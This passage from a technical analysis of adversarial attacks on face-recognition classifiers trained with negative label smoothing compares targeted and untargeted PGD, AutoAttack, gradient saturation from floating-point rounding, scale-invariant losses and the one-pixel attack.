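| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 28.56 → 9.02 | 99.90 → 96.74 | 100.00 → 95.27 | 24.40 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 20.01 → 8.96 | 99.93 → 69.41 | 99.90 → 67.54 | 68.54 |

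A perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class also counts as a successful untargeted attack within the same budget. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, targeted PGD made the network predict a randomly chosen person on 98.52% of images. About 98% of the images must therefore have an adversarial example within 8/255, yet untargeted PGD succeeded on only 13.94%. It missed adversarial examples for at least 84% of the test images.

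Struppek and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is inferred from their published rates. They chose the targets at random and don't say whether the true class could be among them. If it could, about 1 in 530 targets on FaceScrub and 1 in 1,000 on CelebA would be the true class, and the bound would fall by about 0.2 points at most. The targets probably excluded the true class, because the targeted one-pixel attack on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 with α = 0.1 reached its target on 0.00% of images. If the true class had been included, an attack that did nothing would have scored about 0.18%.

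With negative smoothing, targeted PGD succeeded more often than untargeted PGD on five of the six networks, by 53 to 88 percentage points. On the sixth, the CelebA DenseNet-121, targeted PGD succeeded one percentage point less often, but targeted BIM succeeded slightly more often than untargeted BIM (69.41% against 68.18%). On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50, even a single targeted FGSM step succeeded more often than all three untargeted attacks. This pattern is specific to negative smoothing, since untargeted BIM and PGD succeeded on every image with hard labels and with α = 0.1.

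An attacker who wants any wrong answer can therefore pick a wrong class at random and run the targeted attack. This takes no more steps than the untargeted attack, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the network was trained. The FaceScrub ResNet-152 has a robust accuracy of about 1% against targeted BIM, compared with 86% against untargeted PGD.

Negative smoothing lowered the targeted success rates somewhat. For PGD, the drop was less than 1.5 points on two FaceScrub networks, between 4 and 14 points on three others and 32 points on the CelebA DenseNet-121. These drops may partly reflect real robustness, but the pattern across networks makes that doubtful. If negative smoothing moved the decision boundaries further from the images, targeted and untargeted attacks should both become harder on the same networks. Instead, ranking the six networks by untargeted PGD success gives exactly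 the reverse of their ranking by targeted PGD success.

Negative smoothing cut the success rate of targeted FGSM by more than half on all six networks, but running the attack for ten steps recovered most of that loss on five of them. Positive smoothing had a similar effect. Neither sign was consistently better against targeted FGSM, since α = 0.1 gave lower success rates than α = −0.05 on the three FaceScrub networks but higher rates on the three CelebA networks.

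On the CelebA DenseNet-121, untargeted BIM failed on about 32% of images and targeted BIM on about 31%. Struppek and colleagues published only the totals, not results for individual images, so the overlap between these failures is unknown. If both attacks failed on the same images, some of those images might be robust. An attacker who tried both would succeed far more often than with either attack alone if the failures were on different images.

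### Evidence from unstable gradients

Struppek and colleagues concluded that negative smoothing makes networks both more robust to adversarial examples and harder to invert. They based the robustness claim on the success rates of untargeted attacks and did not investigate why robustness improved. Their closest evidence on the cause comes from model inversion, where they measured how the gradients change during an attack.

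The inversion attack searches through the images that a face generator can produce. The generator makes each image from a list of numbers, called a latent vector. At every step, the classifier scores how well the generated face matches the target person, and the attack uses the gradient to adjust the vector. On FaceScrub, the attack takes 50 steps.

The researchers sampled 1,000 starting vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the image gradient at each step and the one before it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Successive gradients were very similar for networks trained with hard labels or α = 0.1. With α = −0.05, the gradient often changed direction, and was sometimes at right angles or even opposed to the previous one. This instability remained when the researchers replaced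 the attack's usual loss with cross-entropy.

They also checked whether this stage of the attack affected the final images. They gave three FaceScrub ResNet-152 networks the same starting vectors and ran the optimisation on each. A separate classifier then recognised the target person in 83.34% of the images from the network trained with hard labels and 85.37% from the one with α = 0.1, but only 17.14% from the one with α = −0.05.

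Struppek and colleagues say inversion fails because of the unstable gradients, and these results fit that explanation. The explanation is harder to extend to evasion, because an inversion attack can change the whole face, while their evasion attacks stay within 8 units of a real photograph. Gradients near that photograph may behave quite differently from those on a path through synthetic faces.

The targeted results are a bigger problem for the unstable-gradient explanation. Inversion aims for a chosen class, so its closest counterpart is a targeted evasion attack. Targeted PGD succeeded on 98.52% of images against the FaceScrub ResNet-152. If gradients near the test images changed direction as erratically as they did during inversion, targeted PGD should have failed often too. Unstable gradients may therefore explain the failed inversions, but not why only the untargeted evasion attacks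 failed.

### Does the protection survive a changed attack?

The networks best protected against inversion were largely the same ones best protected against untargeted evasion. With α = −0.05, the separate classifier recognised the target person least often for the FaceScrub ResNeXt-50 (9.40% of reconstructed images), which also had the lowest untargeted PGD success, and most often for the CelebA DenseNet-121 (72.70%), which had the highest. The two rankings of the six networks differ only in the order of the CelebA ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50. Struppek and colleagues did not draw this comparison, and six networks are a small sample, but it suggests that the two effects may have related causes. If so, whether a better inversion attack gets around the protection also matters for evasion.

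Struppek and colleagues changed one part of their inversion attack at a time. The default attack had an accuracy of 14.34% on a FaceScrub network trained with α = −0.05, compared with 94.32% on a network trained with hard labels. Switching the attack's loss to cross-entropy raised its accuracy on the first network to 23.56%, the highest among six changes. A tenfold higher learning rate, which lets the attack take larger steps, gave 19.44%, and a tenfold lower rate gave 2.72%. The protection therefore looks weaker than it first did, but still substantial.

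Changing the loss and the learning rate together had a much larger effect. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) used the same basic attack on newly trained networks. Switching to cross-entropy and multiplying the learning rate by ten raised the attack's accuracy on a negatively smoothed FaceScrub ResNet-152 from 10.5% to 46.7%. They then applied negative smoothing with a factor of −0.05 to the attack's own loss, which raised accuracy to 69.2%.

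This attack's accuracy also rose on an undefended network, from 82.3% to 96.9%. Negative smoothing still gave some protection, but its advantage shrank from about 72 percentage points to 28. The same changes raised the accuracy of a second inversion method from 8.7% to 53.2% on the negatively smoothed network but slightly lowered it on the undefended one. The standard settings therefore seem to have been particularly poor for attacking negatively smoothed networks.

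The result did not hold for a CelebA ResNet-152 with negative smoothing, where the strongest version of the attack raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 35.9%. On the undefended network, it raised accuracy from 45.9% to 69.5%. Either the protection is stronger on CelebA or the attack needs different changes to overcome it. Smith and colleagues tried only one increase in the learning rate.

When plotted during the standard attack, the gradients of the negatively smoothed FaceScrub network visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack had an accuracy of only 10.5%. The gradients therefore contained useful information about faces that the attack failed to use.

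An earlier experiment by Struppek and colleagues supports the same conclusion with an attack that uses no gradients. They tested a label-only inversion method on small CelebA images. The method uses only the predicted class to estimate the distance to a decision boundary. Its accuracy was 49.00% with hard labels and 48.70% with α = −0.05. They suggested that smoothing changes the information in the logits and confidence scores, which this method doesn't use. An evasion attack that works without using the logits might be similarly unaffected, but they did not test one.

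### Limits of the original tests and a retest with AutoAttack

Struppek and colleagues tested evasion with one negative smoothing factor and one L∞ budget, on two face datasets. For inversion, they also tried weaker factors on the FaceScrub ResNet-152, and attack accuracy fell gradually from 94.32% with hard labels to 80.66% at α = −0.005, 59.87% at −0.01 and 14.34% at −0.05. A similar series for evasion could show whether untargeted success also falls gradually and whether the gap between targeted and untargeted rates widens as untargeted success falls. They report no repeated training runs for the evasion tests, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary between networks trained the same way.

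All six networks were also pre-trained on ImageNet, which may affect the inversion results. In *Rank Matters* (2024), negative smoothing obstructed an inversion attack on a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet, but the effect was weaker when the network was pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large dataset of faces. A practical face-recognition system is more likely to start from a face dataset, so using ImageNet may make negative smoothing look more protective than it would be in use. It is unknown whether pre-training affects evasion in the same way.

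Struppek and colleagues' most important omission is a stronger evasion test. They did not report results for AutoAttack or transfer attacks. AutoAttack's targeted attacks would probably have found many of the adversarial examples that untargeted PGD missed.

Smith and colleagues have since run AutoAttack on four networks trained with negative smoothing, to see whether a network's robustness predicts how easily an attacker can reconstruct its training data rather than to check the earlier evasion results. They don't state the smoothing factor of the defended networks. It was probably −0.05, because they used the original researchers' settings wherever possible and the clean accuracy of their FaceScrub ResNet-152 (91.1%) is close to the 91.45% in the original experiment.

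The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for undefended networks (left of each arrow) and negatively smoothed ones (right). If colour values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget, 0.031, is about 8/255, and the other two are smaller than 1/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 0.0005 (%) | ε = 0.0025 (%) | ε = 0.031 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 94.3 → 91.1 | 85.3 → 78.4 | 5.4 → 6.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
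| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 94.7 → 92.4 | 88.8 → 83.6 | 24.4 → 17.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 84.5 → 80.5 | 67.8 → 55.9 | 3.6 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 85.6 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 14.2 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

AutoAttack fooled the negatively smoothed networks on practically every image at roughly the budget used in the original experiment. These networks are different from the ones in that experiment, so the result doesn't directly correct the earlier figures, but it is consistent with the results of the targeted attacks. Smith and colleagues give only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks, so it is unclear which of them succeeded where untargeted PGD had failed.

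A budget of 0.031 is too large to show small differences. Even the adversarially trained networks in the same test kept at most 12.8% accuracy at this budget, and most kept almost none. Smaller budgets are more informative. At 0.0025, the adversarially trained networks kept between 63% and 89%, while the negatively smoothed ones kept between 1% and 17%.

At those smaller budgets, negative smoothing seems to have made the networks slightly less robust. The negatively smoothed network did worse than the undefended one in 11 of 12 comparisons, including those at a budget of 0.00001, which is not in the table. The exception was the FaceScrub ResNet-152 at 0.0025, with 6.8% against 5.4%.

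Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of this, and for nearly all of it at the smallest budget, where AutoAttack changed few answers on any of these networks. At 0.0005, a difference remains after adjusting for clean accuracy. On the CelebA ResNet-152, the undefended network kept about 80% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 69% for the negatively smoothed one. The gap was between 3 and 6 points on the other three pairs. Each pair has only one network of each kind, so chance differences in training could explain some of the smaller gaps. Gradient masking can't explain why the negatively smoothed networks did worse, because it would make them look more robust than they are.

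Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the original FGSM, BIM and PGD comparison, or a transfer test on negatively smoothed networks. The code page for *Plug and Play Attacks* has offered the weights of the ResNet-152 classifiers since January 2024. Its instructions cover training and inversion but not the evasion tests, though researchers could still use the weights to run AutoAttack or a transfer attack on the original classifiers. That would remove any doubt about differences between the two sets of networks.

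## Why untargeted attacks stall on overconfident models

On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained with α = −0.05, untargeted PGD succeeded on about 14% of test images and targeted PGD on about 99%. The two attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps, and differed only in their loss. The likely cause is that the untargeted loss saturates. Negative smoothing keeps widening the margins, and at very wide margins the untargeted loss has practically no gradient, while the targeted loss still has a large one.

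### Two losses, two gradients

Both attacks use cross-entropy with a one-hot label, so the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus that label. In an untargeted attack, the label is the true class y, so the gradient is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for each wrong class i. If the true class has a probability of 0.9999, its entry is −0.0001 and the wrong classes' entries add up to 0.0001. As p_y approaches 1, every entry approaches zero.

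A targeted attack uses a chosen wrong class t as the label instead. The loss gradient with respect to the logits is then p_y for the true class and p_t − 1 for the target, and these approach +1 and −1 as the network becomes more confident. The attack moves against this gradient, so it lowers the true class's logit and raises the target's. The gradient vanishes only when the target has nearly all the probability, and by then the attack has succeeded.

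A small gradient doesn't stop FGSM, BIM or PGD by itself, since they use only its sign. They stall because computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small gradient can be rounded to zero.

### Margins of 17 and 103

Struppek and colleagues used the software library PyTorch, which computes in 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. These numbers are spaced much more closely near zero than near 1. Adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1, even though the format can represent positive numbers as small as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

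Before computing the softmax, software normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit. The true class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and each wrong class contributes exp(−M_i), where M_i is its margin. If the wrong classes together contribute less than 6 × 10⁻⁸, the sum rounds to 1, the true class's probability becomes exactly 1, and its gradient entry becomes exactly zero. When one wrong class is much closer than the rest, this happens at a margin of about 17. With 529 equally distant wrong classes, as on FaceScrub, the margin must reach about 23 because their contributions add up.

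The wrong classes' own entries round to zero only at a much larger margin. Each is roughly exp(−M_i), which stays above zero in 32-bit arithmetic until the margin reaches about 103. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the same 32-bit threshold, along with 16.64 for 16-bit numbers and 744.44 for 64-bit numbers.

The table shows the calculation for ten classes with equal margins.

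| Margin | True class, exact | True class, 32-bit | Each wrong class, 32-bit | Targeted: true class and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 and −0.99 |
| 10 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 | 0.00005 | 1.00 and −1.00 |
| 20 | −1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 and −1 |
| 50 | −1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1 and −1 |
| 110 | −1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 |

Between the two thresholds, the computed image gradient is Σ p_i ∇z_i instead of the exact Σ p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), so the untargeted attack follows a distorted direction. It still raises the wrong classes' logits, but it lacks the term that lowers the true class's logit. The attack may still succeed, since Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack also begins with only one of the two terms.

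Above a margin of about 103, every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so BIM returns the original image and PGD returns its random starting point. The gradient may reach zero at a somewhat smaller margin, because it can shrink as it passes back through many layers. Some settings also round everything below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero, which lowers the threshold to about 87.

Zero gradients would explain why BIM did barely better than FGSM on the negatively smoothed face classifiers. If the gradient at the original image is zero, BIM's ten steps achieve no more than FGSM's one, and both attacks fail on the same images. PGD starts from a slightly different point, where a few more images may have a usable gradient, which would explain its small lead.

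This explanation has not been tested on the negatively smoothed networks. It depends on how wide their margins are at the test images, and margins above 100 are plausible. The training loss keeps falling as margins widen, and Struppek and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, which scales its updates to the typical size of recent gradients. A small but steady gradient can therefore still change the weights considerably.

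The closest direct observation comes from their small network for points on a plane. They repeated the attack on it without a stopping rule, for 5,000 steps. On the network trained with hard labels, the point kept moving towards the target class's training data. With α = −0.05, it stayed close to the decision boundary, probably because the target's probability was so close to 1 after the crossing that the gradient had almost vanished. An untargeted attack on a face photograph would have the same problem from the start, because the photograph already lies in a region where the model is almost completely confident.

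The attacker can also avoid the problem by changing the label in the attack's loss. With a label smoothed at α = −0.05 on FaceScrub, the true class's entry in the logit gradient is still about −0.05 when its probability is exactly 1. Such a label helped Smith and colleagues' inversion attack, but nobody appears to have tried it for evasion.

### The precedent of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, also produces very large logits, but by a different route:

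1. Train a first network with a softmax that divides all logits by a temperature T, for example 100.
2. Train a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels.
3. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the second network's logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, so they must be large to produce confident answers. A margin of 4.5 after the division requires a margin of 450 before it. When the network is in use, the logits are not divided, so the softmax receives the full margin of 450, far above the point at which 32-bit gradients become zero.

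Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation made attacks much less successful. Carlini and Wagner then removed the protection by using logits instead of probabilities. Their margin loss has no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. Croce and Hein credit Carlini and Wagner with observing the vanishing gradient.

An attacker who knows the temperature can also divide the logits by it. Negative smoothing has no known factor to divide by, because the size of the margins depends on the length of training, the optimiser and the architecture. The attacker would have to measure the logits first, which is easy with full access to the network.

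### Dividing the logits restores the attack

Rescaling all of a classifier's logits does not change its adversarial examples, but it does change the cross-entropy and its gradient. Croce and Hein used this to show how much an attack can depend on the scale of the logits.

One experiment used a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a defence called neural level sets. It ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the image gradient was exactly zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits alone made the attack far more effective.

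Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two largest logits on the same defence and found that it exceeded the 32-bit threshold for most images, with gaps in the thousands. On two other defended networks, including one trained with TRADES, no gap was larger than 10. Logit size therefore varies greatly between networks, and very large logits can go unnoticed because their scale doesn't affect accuracy.

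The same test would work on the negatively smoothed face classifiers, by dividing their logits by a constant and repeating the untargeted attacks without retraining. If saturation is the main cause, untargeted PGD should succeed about as often as targeted PGD. If its success rate stays low whatever the constant, saturation is not the main cause.

### Losses that don't depend on the scale

The margin loss avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses in its targeted form, cancels the scale:

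DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The maximum covers the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the earlier picture of a dog, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified images and is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit.

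The denominator also affects where the attack goes. The loss rises when the second-largest logit approaches the largest while the third stays behind, so the attack tends to concentrate on one rival. For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein use

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The fourth-largest logit prevents the loss from becoming constant, which could otherwise happen when the target is the third-ranked class.

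On 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching away from the cross-entropy therefore mattered more on average than the choice between the other two. On individual networks, however, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

If a network is saturated, either loss should give an untargeted attack a usable gradient. The failure at α = 0.9 would then have a different cause, since switching to the margin loss made almost no difference there.

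Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE, divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest at each step and then applies the ordinary cross-entropy. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. For logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0, the gap is 1,000 and the rescaled logits are 2, 1 and 0. The true class's probability falls from exactly 1 to 0.67, and its gradient entry changes from 0 to −0.33.

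The table compares the losses on two CIFAR-10 defences, with 100 steps per attack and a budget of about 8/255. The last row gives the lowest accuracy on RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences, where the attacks used at least 4,900 steps.

| Attack | Neural level sets | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 84.92% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12% | 55.21% |
| PGD, margin loss | 40.07% | 53.94% |
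| PGD, DLR | 45.10% | 54.11% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 40.06% | 53.22% |
| Best on RobustBench | 39.77% | 53.08% |

PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered the neural level sets network's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while the same attack with rescaled logits lowered it by 41. The negatively smoothed ResNet-152 shows a similar contrast between untargeted and targeted PGD. The choice of loss changed the result by only 2 points on the TRADES network, whose gaps are far below the threshold.

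### How much is due to rounding?

Yu and Xu also attribute the smaller gains, such as the one on TRADES, to floating-point error. They varied the rescaled gap and found that the relative error in the gradient was smallest when the gap was about 1. The error rose to 100% at the underflow threshold and also grew as the gap approached zero. Attack success followed a similar pattern. They also found that some failed attacks brought an image almost to the decision boundary and then stopped, while attacks with MIFPE crossed it.

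Rounding is a convincing explanation for networks with gaps in the thousands, but less so for TRADES. Yu and Xu found that its robust accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed with precision. If rounding errors were holding the attack back, switching to 64-bit numbers should have lowered it, since they are hundreds of millions of times more precise than 32-bit ones.

Rescaling also changes how the attack weights the wrong classes. Suppose an image is close to the boundary, with a logit gap of 0.1 to the nearest rival and 0.5 to each of the other classes. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the nearest rival only about 1.5 times as much weight as each of the others. Dividing the logits by 0.1 raises this to about 55 times, so the attack concentrates on the class it is most likely to reach. This effect doesn't depend on numerical error, and it could explain why MIFPE crosses the boundary. MIFPE may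 also be worth trying on networks trained with strong positive smoothing, where small logits likewise spread the weight across the wrong classes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extended the analysis to targeted attacks. For an attack that hasn't yet succeeded, they take the part of the gradient that matters most and work out the largest relative error that rounding could cause. This bound is inversely proportional to

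- c × (1 − p_y) for an untargeted attack
- c × (p_y − p_t) for a targeted attack while the true class still has the highest logit

where c is the factor that multiplies the logits and the probabilities are those after scaling. Making the logits larger increases c but shrinks 1 − p_y, so the untargeted attack has a best scale. With two classes, the best rescaled gap is about 1.28, and at larger gaps the error grows. For the targeted attack, p_y − p_t approaches 1, so the product keeps increasing with the scale. Yu and colleagues limit the scale only to stop the target's own probability from underflowing.

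Larger logits therefore make the untargeted gradient less accurate and the targeted gradient more accurate. This asymmetry is necessary for saturation to explain the face-recognition results, but the support for it here is theoretical, because Yu and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks. Their improved loss recalculates the best scale at each step but performed only slightly better than MIFPE. On the neural level sets network, robust accuracy was 40.15% with MIFPE and 40.12% with the new loss. Getting the logits into a sensible range seems to matter much more than finding the exact best scale.

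### Overconfident and underconfident text classifiers

The most direct experiments on confidence and apparent robustness come from text classification. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) took ordinary classifiers and changed only the temperature used to compute their probabilities. This made one version extremely overconfident and another extremely underconfident without changing any of their decisions.

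Attacks on text replace words or characters, so they can't take small signed steps as PGD does on an image. Many of them try replacements and keep those that lower the predicted probability of the current class. If that probability is always close to 100%, or always close to 50% with two classes, the differences between replacements are tiny and the search has little basis for choosing one. An attack can therefore stall on an overconfident model even if it uses no gradients.

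The table shows accuracy under four attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The classifier is DeBERTa, a language model, and its clean accuracy is 88.96% in every row.

| Version | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, after calibration | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
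| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, after calibration | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident, after temperature search | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

Overconfidence roughly tripled accuracy under three of the attacks. To undo this gain, the attacker chooses the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on a separate set of examples, attacks the rescaled model, and then feeds the altered texts to the original model. Accuracy under attack then fell to almost exactly that of the ordinary classifier.

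Underconfidence had a smaller effect, which calibration did not remove. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy the most, and using that temperature removed nearly all of the difference. The search needs many more queries than calibration, so someone running the model as an online service would be more likely to notice it.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues tested an adversarial training method that includes a step to normalise the gradients. The resulting model had an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but this fell to 18.36% after calibration. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training had much the same effect.

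Transferring altered texts crafted on the ordinary classifier to this model also lowered its accuracy, but not as much as attacking it after temperature scaling did. Rescaling may likewise reveal more of the vulnerability of a saturated image classifier than a transfer attack does.

#### Some robustness remained after calibration

Raina and colleagues also trained classifiers at a temperature of 200 and calibrated them before attacking them. They used gradient normalisation to limit the loss of clean accuracy, which fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Accuracy under attack rose from 32.40% to 35.83% for BAE, from 18.79% to 26.83% for TextFooler, from 21.36% to 31.49% for PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% for DeepWordBug. Very high temperatures eventually lowered accuracy.

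Raina and colleagues suggest that this training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which makes the predicted class harder to change. Distance between logits can't be the whole reason, since multiplying the logits also pushes them apart and adds no robustness. If the gain is real, training must also have changed which features the model uses. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work, and stronger attacks might reduce the gain.

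Negative smoothing might also add some real robustness, since it encourages large logits, as high-temperature training does. However, Smith and colleagues' AutoAttack results at small budgets suggest otherwise.

### What saturation does not obviously explain

Negative smoothing weakened untargeted PGD much less on the DenseNet-121s than on the other two architectures. Saturation is compatible with this difference if the DenseNets have smaller margins, but it doesn't predict that they do.

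Published calibration errors provide a rough check. If a network were practically 100% confident on every test image, its calibration error would equal its clean error. With α = −0.05 on FaceScrub, the clean error was 0.076 for the ResNeXt-50, 0.086 for the ResNet-152 and 0.079 for the DenseNet-121. Struppek and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.105, 0.147 and 0.153, so each network must have been much less confident on some images. The gap between calibration error and clean error is smallest for the ResNeXt-50, where untargeted PGD did worst, and largest for the DenseNet-121, where it did best.

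This is consistent with saturation, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and calibration error doesn't show whether a margin is 20 or 200. A better test would record the margin and the share of zero gradient entries for every test image, then compare them with the attack's outcome. If saturation is the cause, untargeted PGD should fail mainly where the gradient is zero or badly distorted. Many failures at margins below 17 would point to another cause.

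Targeted PGD also did worse on the DenseNets than on the other networks, which is harder to explain. A targeted gradient doesn't vanish while the true class dominates, so saturation shouldn't weaken this attack. Ten steps may have been too few, or the logits may change in a way that steers the attack in the wrong direction. Running it for several hundred steps with random restarts would test whether the remaining images have adversarial examples for the chosen class. The DenseNets are unlikely to be truly robust, because AutoAttack succeeded on Smith and colleagues' DenseNet-169 networks at about the same budget.

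Saturation doesn't explain why negative smoothing weakened targeted FGSM either. At high confidence, the targeted gradient is the difference between two logit gradients regardless of the logits' scale, so the shape of the logits around the image must have changed. A tester could measure the margin at several points along the FGSM step and compare it with a linear prediction from the gradient at the original image. Larger prediction errors on the negatively smoothed network would show that its gradient stays accurate over a shorter distance.

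Model inversion provides the clearest sign that negative smoothing does more than enlarge the logits. The standard attack uses the Poincaré loss, which Struppek and colleagues describe as a way to reduce vanishing gradients. This loss divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values before comparing them with the target label, so multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The attack still failed on most images, even when it started from the same vectors as on the other networks, so something other than the scale of the logits must have obstructed it.

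A control experiment could separate the effect of larger logits from the effect of changed features. A tester would multiply the logits of a network trained with hard labels until its margins matched those of a negatively smoothed one, then run the same evasion attacks on both. If untargeted PGD dropped to a similar success rate on the rescaled network while targeted PGD stayed near 100%, the size of the logits would be enough to explain the evasion results. Any remaining difference would have to come from the features that negative smoothing had changed.

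## Sparse attacks and the one-pixel results

Struppek and colleagues also tested their face classifiers with the one-pixel attack, a sparse attack that can change a single pixel to any colour. For most of the networks, its raw success rate was higher with negative smoothing, whereas the results for untargeted FGSM, BIM and PGD suggested that negative smoothing made networks harder to fool. Most of the increase comes from images that the networks misclassified before the attack.

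### How the one-pixel attack searches

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each possible change with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. To find a change that fools the network, they used differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones:

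1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Apply each candidate to the original image and record the probability that the network gives to one class. An untargeted attack tries to lower the true class's probability, and a targeted attack tries to raise the target's.
3. Make one child for each candidate from three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c, using a + 0.5 × (b − c).
4. Test each child on the image. If it gives a better probability than the candidate it was paired with, it takes that candidate's place.
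5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, or stop early once the probability passes a set threshold.

For example, let a be (50, 80, 200, 40, 30), b be (120, 60, 90, 100, 220) and c be (100, 100, 50, 20, 60). The child is (60, 60, 220, 80, 110), a reddish pixel at position (60, 60). Su and colleagues printed the formula with b and c added, probably by mistake, since they call it the usual formula, which subtracts c from b.

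The untargeted attack fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the CIFAR-10 images they had initially classified correctly. Targeted attacks succeeded in only 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts. Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 150 images of 227 by 227 pixels. Changing one pixel fooled it on 16.04% of them, but the attack needed 25,600 evaluations on average, each running the network once on a changed image.

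Much of the one-pixel attack's success comes from selecting candidate changes by the probabilities the network outputs. On a noisier version of CIFAR-10, differential evolution fooled a VGG16 network on 63.53% of images, while random one-pixel changes fooled it on 15.57%. The comparison is rough because Su and colleagues say in one place that the random search made 100 tries per image and in another that it used 80,000 evaluations.

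### When the confidence stops moving

Like the text attacks in the previous section, the one-pixel attack uses the network's probabilities to compare candidates. Small differences are enough because the search only checks whether a child scores better than its parent, but the search fails when there is no difference.

This can happen on a saturated network. Suppose the nearest wrong class is 40 below the true class in logits and the other classes are much further away. A pixel that cuts this margin to 20 takes the image halfway to the decision boundary, but in 32-bit arithmetic the true class's probability is exactly 1 before and after the change. The untargeted search therefore gives this pixel the same score as a useless one. It can make progress only if a pixel happens to bring the margin below the threshold of about 17.

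Rounding by an online service would cause the same problem at much smaller margins. If the service reports probabilities to four decimal places, all margins above about 10 look the same.

A targeted search is less vulnerable. The target's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with a margin of 40 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with a margin of 20. A computer can store both numbers, so the search can detect the increase. As with PGD, an attacker could therefore target one class at a time, or rank candidates by their margins if the logits are available.

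Su and colleagues happened to compare two of these approaches on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. When they ran targeted attacks on all nine wrong classes and counted an image as a success if any of them worked, the success rates were 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%. These are close to the rates for the direct untargeted attack, so the choice of approach made little difference on these networks. It could matter much more on a network with very large margins.

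Another experiment by Struppek and colleagues shows that negative smoothing can obstruct an attack that doesn't use gradients. They ran a model inversion attack that uses reinforcement learning and has access only to the network's output scores, on VGG-16 networks trained on small CelebA images. The attack had an accuracy of 52% with hard labels, 65% with α = 0.1 and 19% with α = −0.05. The label-only inversion attack described earlier, which doesn't use the scores, did about equally well with hard labels and α = −0.05. This suggests that negative smoothing makes the scores less useful to an attacker, though it doesn't show whether saturation is the reason.

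### One-pixel results on face recognition

The table gives untargeted one-pixel success rates for the face classifiers compared earlier. The last three columns give the success rate minus the clean error, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | α = 0.1 (%) | α = 0 (%) | α = −0.05 (%) | α = 0.1, above clean error | α = 0, above clean error | α = −0.05, above clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
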